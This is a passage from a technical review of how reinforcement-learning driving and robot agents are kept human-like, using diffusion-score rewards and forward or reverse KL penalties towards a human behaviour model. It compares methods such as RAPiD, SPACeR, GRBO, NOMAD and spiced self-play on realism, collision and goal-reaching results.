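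The mixing value τ serves as the noise level. The clean motion is unrelated to the agent's when τ is near 0 and almost identical to it when τ is near 1, where the reward carries no information. Cheng and colleagues tested intermediate values in simulated tennis, where the robot had to play a forehand or a backhand on command. They measured how unevenly it had learned the two strokes, from 0 (both equally well) to 1 (only one of them). The imbalance was 0.24 at τ = 0.2 and 0.73 at τ = 0.8.

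Because the reference comes from the agent's own motion, the reward tends to reinforce whatever the agent already does. For example, a driving agent that always passed obstacles on the left would mostly receive references that pass on the left.

### Results from humanoids and robot arms

No known study has trained a driving agent on a denoising-error reward, so the evidence comes from simulated people and robots. Mu and colleagues report that their method produces motion similar in quality to that from adversarial imitation. It needed only three seconds of walking, jogging and running clips to produce a character that followed a wide range of target speeds and changed gait between them.

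Cheng and colleagues compared the main options on a humanoid robot that had to reach a goal or follow steering commands. They gave each method the same recorded motion and measured the Fréchet distance to human motion, scaled so that two separate sets of human data are 1 apart.

| Source of the human-likeness reward | Reaching a goal | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| None, task reward only | 233 | 193 |
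| Discriminator trained alongside the agent | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Frozen discriminator from the other task | 316 | 253 |
| Frozen diffusion model (Mu and colleagues' reward) | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| Frozen flow-matching model | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The driving literature lacks this comparison between frozen and adversarial rewards. The discriminator that kept learning did best, and the frozen diffusion model removed nearly all of the gap but lost some accuracy. The frozen discriminator did worse than using no human data at all, presumably because it had only learned to detect one particular agent's mistakes. All the agents completed their tasks about equally well, so the gains in human likeness did little to reduce task performance here.

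These were easy tasks with frequent task rewards. In tennis, the task reward arrived only around the moment of contact, and a general motion model didn't help. The robot hit 8% of balls with the task reward alone, 2% with Mu and colleagues' reward and 7% with flow matching. A general model rewards any natural tennis movement, including a good swing at the wrong time. When the models also received the point, direction and time of the intended hit, the hit rates rose to 80% and 81% respectively.

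*EXPERTGEN* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in SMP, Mu and colleagues' method, when robot arms were rewarded only for completing a task. SMP opened a drawer 99.9% of the time but succeeded between 0% and 2.1% of the time on the other seven tasks. The diffusion model trained on the demonstrations did better on all seven when run on its own. *EXPERTGEN*'s method uses reinforcement learning to choose the random noise from which the diffusion model generates each action, and it succeeded at least 52% of the time on every task. The demonstrations came from scripted programs rather than people, and SMP was designed for whole-body movement, so the comparison is better evidence about rare task rewards than about human-likeness.

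In *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (August 2026), Mo, Gu and colleagues tried to supply the missing context automatically. Their method uses the agent's more successful attempts to learn which human motions suit the current situation, then trains a small add-on to correct the frozen diffusion model's noise prediction. This improved final performance and learning speed on all five of their tasks, though the final gains were generally smaller than when they applied the same idea to a discriminator.

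For driving, the diffusion model probably needs the agent's route as an input. Without it, the reward doesn't reflect which way the agent should turn at a junction, a problem shared by tokenised models that aren't given the destination. Driving agents usually get frequent evidence of progress, so they may not fail as completely as the tennis players did.

### Putting the score into the policy update

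The second approach uses the score itself, which is a direction and not a number. Suppose a policy π_θ outputs one definite plan a for each observation o, and a critic Q(o, a) estimates how good the plan is. The update changes the policy's parameters θ along

(∇ₐQ(o, a) + (1/β) ∇ₐ log p(a | o)) ∇_θ π_θ(o)

The first term moves the plan towards higher critic values. The second term, the human model's score, moves it towards more human-like motion. β sets how freely the policy can depart from the human model.

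For a Gaussian human model with spread s₀, the two terms balance at a deviation of βgs₀² from the human mean, where g is the critic's gain per metre. The policy therefore deviates most where human drivers differ most. With β = 1 and g = 0.5, the plan settles 4.5 centimetres from the human mean where s₀ is 0.3 metres, and 2 metres away where s₀ is 2 metres.

A scalar reward measures only how good the agent's last movement was, so PPO has to find the better direction by trying many movements. The score gives the direction for every coordinate at once, and it stays strong far from the data. In the Gaussian example, the expected push at noise level s is sd/(s₀² + s²), which grows in proportion to the deviation d, whereas the slope of the bounded reward almost vanishes. But the method requires plans that vary continuously and a critic with a usable gradient, so it can't be used with policies that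 choose from a fixed list of movements.

Like a KL term in the loss, the score term does not account for the situations a plan leads to. Ji and colleagues prove that this matters less if people choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q*/α). Here Q* is the long-run value of an action to them, including a bonus for keeping options open, and α measures how random their choices are. The score is then the gradient of Q* divided by α, so it already reflects the driver's foresight. The proof does not show how closely real drivers fit this formula.

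### RAPiD, a planner regularised by a diffusion score

Reddy, Barua and colleagues (2026), in *RAPiD*, applied this kind of update to driving. Their starting point was DiffusionPlanner, an existing model trained on human driving that plans well but needs many denoising steps and takes about 100 milliseconds per plan. The first version of RAPiD trains a fast replacement in three stages:

1. A scoring program rates recorded human trajectories for collisions, time to collision, staying on the road, following traffic rules and comfort.
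2. A critic learns to predict those scores, including their future consequences, from the recordings alone.
3. A new network learns to output one trajectory per scene. Its updates combine the critic's gradient with the frozen DiffusionPlanner's score.

To estimate the score, the program adds noise ε to the new network's plan, uses DiffusionPlanner to compute a prediction ε̂ of that noise, and takes ε̂ − ε as the correction. Subtracting ε doesn't change the average correction, because ε has a mean of zero. The finished planner runs in a single pass without denoising, so it is about eight times as fast as DiffusionPlanner.

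Reddy and colleagues tested the fast planner on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built from recorded traffic. It scored higher than DiffusionPlanner when the other cars followed their recorded paths, but lower when they reacted to the planner's car. It also did better than other learned planners on interPlan, a set of harder situations such as roadworks and crashed vehicles.

They have since replaced the score-based update. In the revised version, they note that a planner with a single output discards other safe manoeuvres, which is a drawback in traffic where several responses may be valid. This is the mode-seeking problem again. The new network generates 32 candidate plans in two denoising steps, and the critic picks one. A plan takes 18 milliseconds to produce.

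On nuPlan's main validation scenes, the revised planner scored 90.0 against DiffusionPlanner's 89.9 with replayed traffic, and 82.1 against 82.8 with reactive traffic. Reddy and colleagues attribute the reactive shortfall to a reward that favours safety margins and comfort over progress. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner whose scoring function they adapted for the critic, scored higher in both settings, with 92.8 and 92.1.

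In reactive traffic, having the critic choose among the 32 candidates instead of picking one at random raised the score from 79.2 to 82.1 and the no-collision score from 0.939 to 0.955. In this version, the diffusion model generates human-like options and the task reward determines which one is used, so no weight is needed to balance human-likeness against task reward when the car drives.

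## Matching the whole human distribution with a KL penalty

A likelihood reward is highest for an agent that always takes the most probable human action. A KL penalty instead compares all of the policy's action probabilities with the human model's, so an agent avoids the penalty completely only if its driving varies as much as people's does. With policy π and human model p, the *reverse KL* is

KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a))

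Suppose again that 60% of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and 40% on the right. An agent with the same split has a penalty of zero, because every logarithm is log 1 = 0. An agent that passes on the left 80% of the time has a penalty of 0.09, and one that always passes on the left has a penalty of log(1/0.6) = 0.51.

### Reverse and forward KL

The *forward KL* swaps the two distributions:

KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/π(a))

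Both are zero when the distributions match, but they penalise different kinds of mismatch. In the last two rows of the table, the agent keeps the human split 90% of the time and drives onto the pavement the other 10%.

| Agent's behaviour | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Left 60%, right 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Left 99%, right 1% | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Always left | 0.51 | Infinite |
| Pavement 10%, human probability one in a million | 1.06 | 0.11 |
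| Pavement 10%, human probability 10⁻²⁰ | 4.28 | 0.11 |

Reverse KL penalizes an agent lightly for dropping a human habit and heavily for doing something people don't do. Forward KL does the opposite. Its penalty is infinite if the agent never passes on the right, which people sometimes do, but it penalizes driving on the pavement only to the extent that this takes probability away from normal driving.

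The last two rows also explain why near-zero human probabilities destabilise the reverse form. A model trained on finite data can't reliably distinguish a probability of one in a million from 10⁻²⁰, yet the penalty quadruples. The effect on training is similar. A policy network outputs one number per action, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities. The gradient of each penalty with respect to the logit of action a is

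reverse: π(a) · [log(π(a)/p(a)) − KL(π ‖ p)]

forward: π(a) − p(a)

The forward gradient always lies between −1 and 1. For driving onto the pavement, it is 0.1 in both rows, while the reverse gradient is 1.0 in the first and 3.9 in the second. This instability in the reverse gradient led Chang and colleagues to set a minimum for the probabilities of a cloned human model. They also report that a clone-based penalty made training unstable at weights above 0.01, whereas training with their tokenised model remained stable at weights up to 1, with similar results.

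Forward KL has another advantage when the human model receives more information than the agent. Suppose a queue stands just beyond the agent's view 10% of the time. The human model brakes with probability 0.99 if there is a queue and 0.01 if there isn't, so people brake in 10.8% of the situations that look like this to the agent. Minimising the average forward KL gives the weighted arithmetic average of the two distributions, so the agent also brakes 10.8% of the time. Reverse KL gives a normalised geometric average with the same weights, so the agent brakes only 2.5% of the time.

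Cornelisse and colleagues use forward KL. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* also uses it, because it penalises the agent for dropping actions that are likely under the human model. Chang and colleagues use reverse KL in their published method, although their project page gives the forward formula. No driving study reports a full comparison of the two directions with everything else fixed.

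### How far reward can move the agent

With reverse KL, a short derivation gives the best policy for a single decision. Let r(a) be the expected reward for action a, and let β be the penalty weight. The agent maximises

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π ‖ p)

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(a) log( π(a) / (p(a) exp(r(a)/β)) )

The numbers p(a) exp(r(a)/β) don't sum to 1, so divide them by their total, Z, and call the resulting distribution π\*. Then

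J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π = π\*. The best policy is therefore

π\*(a) = p(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

In other words, the agent starts from the human probabilities and tilts them towards actions with higher reward. A smaller β tilts them more.

Suppose people brake 20% of the time in some situation, and continuing causes a collision, which has the usual penalty of 0.75. At β = 1, the weight on continuing is 0.8 × exp(−0.75) = 0.38, so the agent brakes with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.38) = 0.35. It still collides about two times in three. At β = 0.1, the weight on continuing falls to 0.0004 and the agent brakes with probability 0.998.

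The tilt multiplies human probabilities, so it adds little probability to actions that people almost never take. If the human model gives braking a probability of one in a million, β = 0.1 raises it only to 0.002. The agent brakes more often than not only if β is below about 0.75/log(10⁶) = 0.054. If the human probability is exactly zero, the agent never brakes, however large the reward.

Forward KL has a different optimum, π(a) = βp(a)/(μ − r(a)), where μ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The table gives the calculated probability of braking under each form.

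| How often people brake | β | Agent brakes, reverse KL | Agent brakes, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.90 |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.000002 | 0.000004 |
| One in a million | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.87 |

An agent under forward KL can therefore learn an emergency manoeuvre that is missing from the human data, but it also keeps some probability on every common human action, even a disastrous one. As β falls, the probability of the disastrous action shrinks only in proportion to β, whereas under reverse KL it shrinks exponentially. In the 20% case, the chance of continuing falls below one in a thousand when β is below about 0.09 with reverse KL, or about 0.0009 with forward KL.

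The weights in published papers aren't directly comparable to these values of β. Chang and colleagues' version of PPO, for instance, divides advantages by their standard deviation before each update. If that standard deviation is 0.1, a weight of 1 in the loss corresponds to β = 0.1 in the formula. This may partly explain why their agents could learn with a weight that looks too large.

### In the loss or in the reward

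The formula covers one decision. If the penalty is part of the reward, a similar formula holds for a whole drive, with r(a) replaced by the action's long-run value, which includes later penalties.

Chang et al. and Cornelisse et al. instead put the penalty in the loss, where it affects only the current action. Because the penalty never enters the return, the agent can't reduce it by crashing early, so this approach avoids the main danger of a log-likelihood reward.

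### The precedent in Diplomacy

The idea came to driving from games. In a zero-sum game such as chess, self-play can produce an agent that is strong against any opponent. In Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances, success depends partly on what the other players expect. Conventions that agents learn by playing with copies of themselves may therefore not work with people, as in traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues trace the solution to work from 2022 that added a KL penalty towards a model of human play, both during learning and when the agent searched for its next move. The resulting agents coordinated better with human partners.

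### SPACeR's design

Chang and colleagues' method, SPACeR, keeps the likelihood reward and subtracts a KL penalty from the PPO objective:

objective = PPO objective − β KL(π(· | o) ‖ p(· | s))

Here s is the whole scene and o is what the individual agent observes. The human model p is SMART fine-tuned with CAT-K, and has 3.2 million parameters. The agent is a plain feedforward network with 65,000 parameters.

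The group trained the policy in GPUDrive, a simulator that runs many recorded scenes in parallel on a GPU. They used 10,000 Waymo scenes, and the policy controlled up to 64 vehicles in each while pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths. Each run lasted a billion steps and took one to two days on a single data-centre GPU.

The group also changed how agents use their goals. In earlier work, agents disappeared when they reached their goals, which gave them a reason to rush and emptied the road as the episode went on. SPACeR's agents train both with and without a goal in their observation, so that they learn to drive sensibly either way.

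The comparison includes two other self-play agents, PPO, which is trained only on the task reward, and HR-PPO (human-regularised PPO), which is Chang and colleagues' version of Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method, with a behavioural clone as the human model. The other two entries are the tokenised models themselves, SMART before and after CAT-K fine-tuning, each controlling every vehicle. Kinematic realism is the part of the realism score that covers speed and acceleration. Distance is the average gap between the recorded path and the closest of 32 simulated ones.

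| Method | Realism | Kinematic realism | Distance | Collisions | Off-road | Scenes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.710 | 0.327 | 12.7 m | 3.8% | 5.3% | 212 |
| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 0.341 | 12.3 m | 4.4% | 5.3% | 212 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.411 | 4.1 m | 3.6% | 5.6% | 212 |
| SMART | 0.720 | 0.450 | 1.8 m | 17% | 13% | 22.5 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.766 | 0.490 | 1.5 m | 6% | 9% | 22.5 |

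SPACeR improved on plain PPO mainly in how the cars speed up and slow down. Kinematic realism rose by 0.084, the score for interactions with other vehicles by 0.028, and the score for following the map by 0.005. This is consistent with videos on the project page, where the PPO agents stop and start and SPACeR's agents drive more smoothly.

The table doesn't show that the penalty makes self-play agents safer. SPACeR's collision rate was 0.2 percentage points lower than PPO's, but it varied by about one point between runs, and SPACeR's agents left the road slightly more often than PPO's. An earlier table on Chang and colleagues' project page gives the opposite order, with collision rates of 1.0% for PPO and 2.0% for SPACeR.

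SPACeR's agents are less realistic than the CAT-K human model that guided them, but they collide and leave the road about 40% less often. We would expect such a shift from the tilted optimum, because the agent can give less probability to human-model actions that lead to a crash. The agents are also about fifty times smaller than the human model and simulate traffic more than nine times as fast, which matters to engineers who want to test a self-driving car in millions of scenes.

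### Which parts of the reward mattered

Chang and colleagues then trained agents with different combinations of rewards and penalties. Infraction penalties are the charges for collisions and leaving the road.

| Training signal | Realism | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 m |
| Goal reward and likelihood reward | 0.69 | 21.1 m |
| Goal reward and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.1 m |
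| KL penalty and infraction penalties | 0.74 | 4.7 m |
| The same, with likelihood reward | 0.74 | 4.7 m |

The KL penalty accounts for almost all of the improvement. Adding the likelihood reward to it made no visible difference, so the method apparently doesn't need that half, which accounts for later states.

The goal reward was also unnecessary for realism. Without it, the agent has less reason to hurry, and the human model already favours moving along the road at a normal pace. However, the realism score doesn't measure whether a car reaches its destination, which a robotaxi must do even though simulated traffic may not need to.

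Training curves show why the likelihood reward had so little effect. With that reward alone, the average log-probability of the agents' actions rose steadily while their entropy fell, which is the mode-seeking effect from the passing example. As the policy narrows, it also samples alternative actions less often, so training is less likely to find one that earns more task reward. The KL penalty reaches its minimum when the policy matches the human model, so it does not reward further narrowing. In the experiments, it raised the log-probability while preserving entropy.

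The loss of variety shows in the agents' driving. Chang and colleagues tested agents that always took their most probable action and agents that sampled from their five most probable actions. The likelihood reward slightly improved realism in the first test and reduced it in the second, whereas the KL penalty improved it in both. Low variety may also explain part of the 21-metre distance in the table, because 32 nearly identical drives are less likely to include one close to the recorded drive.

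In further experiments, the policy controlled every road user, including pedestrians and cyclists, instead of only the vehicles. Realism for pedestrians and cyclists was 0.648 with PPO, 0.668 with HR-PPO and 0.729 with SPACeR. Removing the KL penalty from SPACeR lowered their realism to 0.607, the largest drop from removing any component, while removing the goal reward lowered it only to 0.728.

### How far the result generalises

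SPACeR ran its ablation in one simulator, on one dataset, with one small network. It tested the likelihood reward alone at only two weights, 0.001 and 0.01, so a larger weight, or one of the baselines that remove the advantage of standing still, might have worked better. The human model and the realism score both derive from Waymo recordings, which favours any method that stays close to that model.

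The comparison with HR-PPO doesn't show what makes a human model good. HR-PPO's clone has only the agent's local view, while SPACeR's model receives the whole scene. The two methods also use different KL directions in the final version of the paper, which reports HR-PPO with forward KL, the better of its two variants, and SPACeR with reverse KL. The first submission used reverse KL for both. The 0.025 difference in realism could come from any of these choices. SPACeR's results changed little with a much smaller tokenised model, which suggests that size isn't the explanation.

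Cornelisse and colleagues also object that some of SPACeR's human-likeness might have come from the pedestrians and cyclists, which replayed human recordings during training, rather than from the penalty. The replays could have made both SPACeR and PPO more realistic, but they can't explain the difference between the two, since both trained among the same replays.

Their own experiment controls every road user in training, which removes the problem. It also differs from SPACeR in its simulator, human model, KL direction and amount of practice, yet realism rose by 0.045, compared with 0.031 for SPACeR. More than one study therefore shows that a KL penalty improves realism, but only one has found that a likelihood reward adds nothing to that benefit.

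### Fine-tuning the human model itself

SPACeR trains a new agent from random behaviour and uses the human model only as a guide. Engineers can instead start with the human model and improve it with reinforcement learning. The agent then drives like a person from the start of training, which only has to correct its mistakes.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, did this without a KL penalty. They trained a transformer to predict recorded motion, then let it drive all the road users in a scene and gave each one the reward

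r = −(distance from its recorded position) − λ · (1 if it is in a collision, otherwise 0)

The first term keeps the agent human-like. With imitation alone, a model of 1 million parameters scored 0.490 for realism, and fine-tuning raised this to 0.597. Training from scratch with the same reward reached 0.320, barely above the 0.287 for cars that keep a constant velocity. These scores aren't comparable with SPACeR's because they come from an older version of the benchmark, on which the recorded driving scored 0.722.

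The distance term treats one recorded path as the only right answer, even if other drivers would have chosen differently. Some aspects of the motion became less human-like, such as turning speed, whose score fell from 0.504 to 0.451. Raising the collision term's weight λ from 0 to 2 improved the collision score from 0.834 to 0.863, but at λ = 10 the score was back to 0.831 and the average distance from the recorded path had grown from 2.4 to 3.1 metres. Peng and colleagues suspect that collisions are too rare and noisy a signal to dominate the reward.

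*Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (Seong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaces the distance term with a reverse KL penalty. Its method, Group Relative Behavior Optimization (GRBO), starts from SMART and keeps a frozen copy of it as the human model.

1. The current model drives the scene eight times.
2. Each vehicle gets a reward of −1 for a run in which it collides and 0 otherwise.
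3. The program subtracts the vehicle's average over the eight runs. If it collides in two of them, each of those runs has an advantage of −0.75 and each safe run has +0.25.
4. The update raises the probability of actions from the safe runs, lowers the probability of actions from the others, and applies a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 towards the frozen copy.

If a vehicle has no collisions in any of the eight runs, all its advantages are zero and only the KL penalty affects its driving. The method needs no critic because it compares each run with the others. It also needs no recorded future for comparison, and it used only 10% of the training scenes.

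| Model | Collisions | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 4.8% | 0.766 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 4.4% | 0.767 |
| SMART fine-tuned with Peng and colleagues' algorithm | 3.5% | 0.755 |
| SMART with GRBO | 2.7% | 0.763 |

GRBO cut collisions by 44% with almost no loss of realism. In the 10% of scenes where SMART was most likely to crash, collisions fell from 24.9% to 17.1% and realism fell from 0.740 to 0.730. The SMART model used with GRBO drives better than the version Chang and colleagues trained, which collided in 17% of cases, so the two sets of results don't show which method is better.

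Seong and colleagues also varied the KL weight. Lowering it reduced collisions further but made the driving less human-like, and raising it did the reverse. Applied to whole runs, the one-step formula suggests that even a weight of 0.1 would make a crash about 22,000 times less likely relative to a safe run. Collisions fell by less than half, so training probably stopped far from the formula's optimum, or many of the crashes were unavoidable. The weight may therefore matter mostly because it controls how quickly the model moves away from human driving.

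Peng and colleagues' from-scratch agent had no human model to guide it, so their results don't compare fine-tuning with SPACeR's approach, but the practical differences are fairly clear. A fine-tuned model starts out highly realistic and mostly stays that way. It also starts in situations close to the recordings, where the frozen copy's probabilities are most reliable, whereas a new agent starts by driving randomly. However, the fine-tuned model is as large and slow as the original. SPACeR's agent is somewhat less realistic, but it needs only a local view and is small enough to simulate traffic with little compute.

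NOMAD, the method in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, lies between the two. It fine-tunes a behavioural clone by self-play, with a forward KL penalty for diverging from the original clone. The clone and the finished agent have the same local observations and actions, so neither has information the other lacks. Trained on driving in Boston, the clone reached its goal in 42% of Singapore scenes, with a realism score of 0.680. After a billion steps of self-play on Singapore maps, the best versions reached their goals in 87–94% of scenes, with realism scores of 0.757–0.770.

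## Balancing human-likeness against collisions and goals

People seldom brake or swerve hard, so a model of their driving assigns low probability to the manoeuvres that prevent a crash. The weight on human-likeness in the reward determines whether the agent still makes these manoeuvres.

### An emergency stop

Suppose a Gaussian human model expects a car to slow gently, at −1 m/s², when avoiding a collision takes −6 m/s² for ten steps. A collision has a penalty of 0.75, and the human-likeness weight α is 0.01. Compared with doing what the model expects, the emergency stop lowers the agent's return by

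10 × α × 5² / (2σ²) = 125 α/σ²

With σ = 1 m/s², the penalty for the stop is 1.25, so the agent does better by crashing. With σ = 2 m/s², the penalty falls to 0.31, and the agent brakes. Braking is better only if 125 α/σ² is below 0.75, which means α/σ² must be below 0.006. An engineer can meet this condition by lowering α or raising σ.

The calculation applies only if the agent can still reach its goal after a crash, as some simulators allow. If the agent also loses a goal reward of 1 when it crashes, the threshold rises to 1.75/125 = 0.014.

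Because the penalty grows with the square of the deviation, the agent also gains by braking early. If it detects the hazard a second sooner, it can lose the same 6 m/s over twenty steps at −3 m/s². With σ = 1, the deviation penalty then falls from 1.25 to 0.40, which is less than the collision penalty.

The conflict mostly disappears if the human model reacts to the hazard as a person would. If its mean shifts to −5 m/s², the full stop loses only 0.05 in human-likeness, and the threshold for α/σ² rises from 0.006 to 0.15. An agent that stays at −1 m/s² now loses 0.80 in human-likeness on top of the collision penalty, so braking scores higher on both parts of the reward.

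But a model may not react in this way. Rowe and colleagues show a cloned driver that kept its course while the car in front slowed down, and hit it from behind. They attribute the failure to how few such situations were in the training data. The same network trained through self-play slowed down early and then steered round the stopped car. Across their tests, the cloned driver collided at 5.3 m/s on average and the self-play version at 1.95 m/s. A human model with the clone's flaw would still predict an acceleration of about −1 m/s² when the agent needs −6 m/s², so it is safer to choose a weight that works for a model that doesn't react.

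Another remedy is to penalise deviations along the road less than deviations across it. Zhao and colleagues weight lengthwise deviations a fifth as heavily, which gives the car more freedom to adjust its speed. In the example, this would reduce the penalty for the stop from 1.25 to 0.25 while leaving the penalty for drifting out of the lane unchanged.

### When human-likeness helps the task

The weight can also be too low. At a discount factor of 0.99, arriving after 38 steps instead of 64 increases the agent's return by about 0.16. Suppose that to arrive early, the agent must spend two seconds accelerating 3 m/s² harder than the human model predicts. The penalty is 20 × 3²/2 × α/σ² = 90 α/σ², which exceeds the gain only if α/σ² is above about 0.0017. In this example, a ratio between 0.0017 and 0.006 stops the agent from hurrying without making a crash worthwhile.

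Human-like driving helps partly because it is slower and partly because an agent that shares people's conventions can anticipate what they will do. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched their agents in 50 randomly chosen scenes and gave two reasons why those trained with a human model hit fewer replayed cars. These agents' driving style matched the recorded drivers', which made the other cars easier to anticipate, and they kept larger gaps.

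The difference was greatest where paths crossed. When driving among replayed drivers, agents trained without a human model collided in 40–65% of cases where their path crossed at least one other vehicle's. For agents trained with a human model, the collision rate was only about 5–8 percentage points higher than in self-play. Average collision rates understate this effect because 73% of the recorded vehicles never crossed another vehicle's path.

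A shared human model may also keep separately trained agents compatible with each other. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* paired agents from five training runs that differed only in their random seed. At one typical stage of training, the agents reached their goals 92.7% of the time, both with copies of themselves and with agents from the other runs. All the agents had the same human model, so the test doesn't show how well they would have coordinated without one.

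### The first driving results

In 2024, Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained their HR-PPO agents on 200 scenes, using a human model cloned from 30 minutes of driving. The only task reward was +1 for reaching the goal. The simulator removed vehicles that crashed or left the road, so an agent that crashed lost only its chance of reaching the goal.

They tried nine penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.2 and chose 0.06. The table compares the resulting agents with plain self-play.

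| Test | Human model | Goal reached | Off-road | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training scenes, self-play | No | 93.4% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Training scenes, self-play | Yes | 93.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Unseen scenes, self-play | No | 85.7% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Unseen scenes, self-play | Yes | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Unseen scenes, log replay | No | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Unseen scenes, log replay | Yes | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

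The paper's headline figures, 93% success and 3% collisions, come from self-play on the training scenes, where copies of the agent drive every vehicle. The reduction in self-play collisions isn't reliable. When the researchers repeated training with ten random seeds on 50 scenes, agents with the human model collided slightly more often (5.0% compared with 3.3%) and reached fewer goals. The improvement is much larger when the agent drives among replayed drivers, which is also the more relevant test of driving among people.

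The off-road rate rose with the weight. Cornelisse and Vinitsky attribute this to mistakes the agents copied from the clone, although the agents ignored most of its bad actions.

### Spiced self-play

In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues used the same idea with far more training. They called it *spiced self-play* because a small amount of human data has a large effect. Each agent trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, on up to 50,000 scenes. The KL penalty had a fixed weight of 0.075.

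The agents were tested on 10,000 unseen scenes. They were also run ten times on each of the 200 scenes in which the test car's path crossed the most other paths. All columns after the second are for log replay.

| Human data | Collisions, self-play | Collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road | At-fault, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
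| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. Total collisions fell by less, because those that weren't the agent's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. Cars replayed from recordings can't slow down for the car in front, so they probably ran into the agents that drove at a more human pace. With only ten minutes of data, the rise in these collisions outweighed the drop in at-fault ones, and total collisions were higher than with no human data.

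The agents also left the road about twice as often. Collisions and off-road events together total 3.3% without human data, 3.4% with 30 minutes of it and 2.5% with 30 hours. The smallest useful amount of data therefore changed the kind of failure more than the number of failures. The extra off-road events may come from the data, since replaying the rounded human actions also took some cars off the road.

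The remaining collisions were much less severe, however. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated the change in the agent's velocity at impact, a strong predictor of injury. For two cars of equal mass, this is 55% of the speed at which they approach each other. With human data, the worst impact fell from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s. Without human data, 23.3% of 213 at-fault collisions exceeded 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. Human data reduced this share to 2.0% of 62, a drop from about 50 severe collisions to one in the same 10,000 scenes. This is a stronger safety result than the fall in the collision rate.

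The human model also made the agents' timing more human. It lengthened episodes, and it cut the average error along the direction of travel from 13.3 to 5.6 metres and the sideways error from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. In the videos, agents without human data drove very fast and swerved around the replayed cars, while agents with it left larger gaps and gave way at junctions.

In the hard scenes, at-fault collisions rose to 2.1–2.8% for agents with at least 30 minutes of data. The large imitation model had a similar rate, 2.7%, but reached its goal without incident in only 43% of these runs, compared with 93% for agents with 30 minutes of data. Some collisions were almost unavoidable because a replayed car cut in abruptly. Cornelisse and colleagues also point out that nine-second scenes contain few difficult interactions, so the agents seldom practise them.

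The benefit was smaller when the other cars could react. In the same hard scenes, with traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts each car's speed to keep a safe gap, the at-fault collision rate was 3.8% without human data, 2.8% with 30 minutes and 3.6% with 3 hours. With standard errors of about 0.4 points, the 3-hour result is indistinguishable from no improvement. Part of the advantage in log replay may therefore depend on the other cars being unable to respond.

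Increasing the variety of training scenes reduced collisions more than adding human data did. For agents trained with 30 minutes of human data, going from 10 to 50,000 scenes cut at-fault collisions in the hard scenes from 34.6% to 2.6%. For agents trained without human data, the same increase cut them from 46.2% to 4.9%.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents directly among replayed drivers. These agents had an even lower at-fault collision rate in log replay, at 0.2–0.3%, but it rose to 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. An agent can learn to exploit traffic that never reacts, so a low collision rate in log replay doesn't guarantee safe driving elsewhere.

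### Trading success for realism

NOMAD, which adapts a cloned driver to a new city, shows the trade-off most clearly. It gives its KL penalty a weight of 0.08, rewards reaching the goal with 1, and subtracts 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.

The researchers saved many versions of the agent during training and plotted each one's success rate against its realism score. The best versions form a *Pareto frontier*, meaning no other version is better on both measures. In Singapore, moving along the frontier from 87% to 94% success lowered realism by only about 0.012. In Boston, success rose by about 16 percentage points while realism fell by 0.011, though results varied more between runs. The paper suggests choosing the version with the highest success rate, which requires no human driving data from the new city.

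All the points on this frontier come from a single weight. As training continued, success rose and realism slowly declined, so choosing when to stop had much the same effect as choosing a weight. In a separate sensitivity study, smaller weights gave higher success and lower realism, larger weights did the opposite, and 0.08 gave the best balance. The results appear only in a graph, but every weight tested improved substantially on the original clone.

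The main drawback of human-likeness here seems to be lateness. In Singapore, 7.7% of all vehicles failed to reach their goals, and 6.5% of all vehicles ran out of time without colliding or leaving the road. Agents trained without the human model almost always arrived in time. However, success only means arriving within nine seconds. A collision doesn't end the episode, so a car that hits another and still arrives counts as a success. The frontier therefore describes the trade-off between realism and arriving on time, but doesn't cover safety.

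### Why weights don't transfer

The table lists the weights that worked in each study.

| Study | Human model | KL direction | Weight | Collision penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky | Clone, 30 minutes | Forward | 0.06 | None |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | Clone, 10 minutes to 30 hours | Forward | 0.075 | 1 |
| NOMAD | Clone, 3,200 scenes | Forward | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Chang and colleagues | Clone, full Waymo dataset | Both tried | 0.01 at most | 0.75 |
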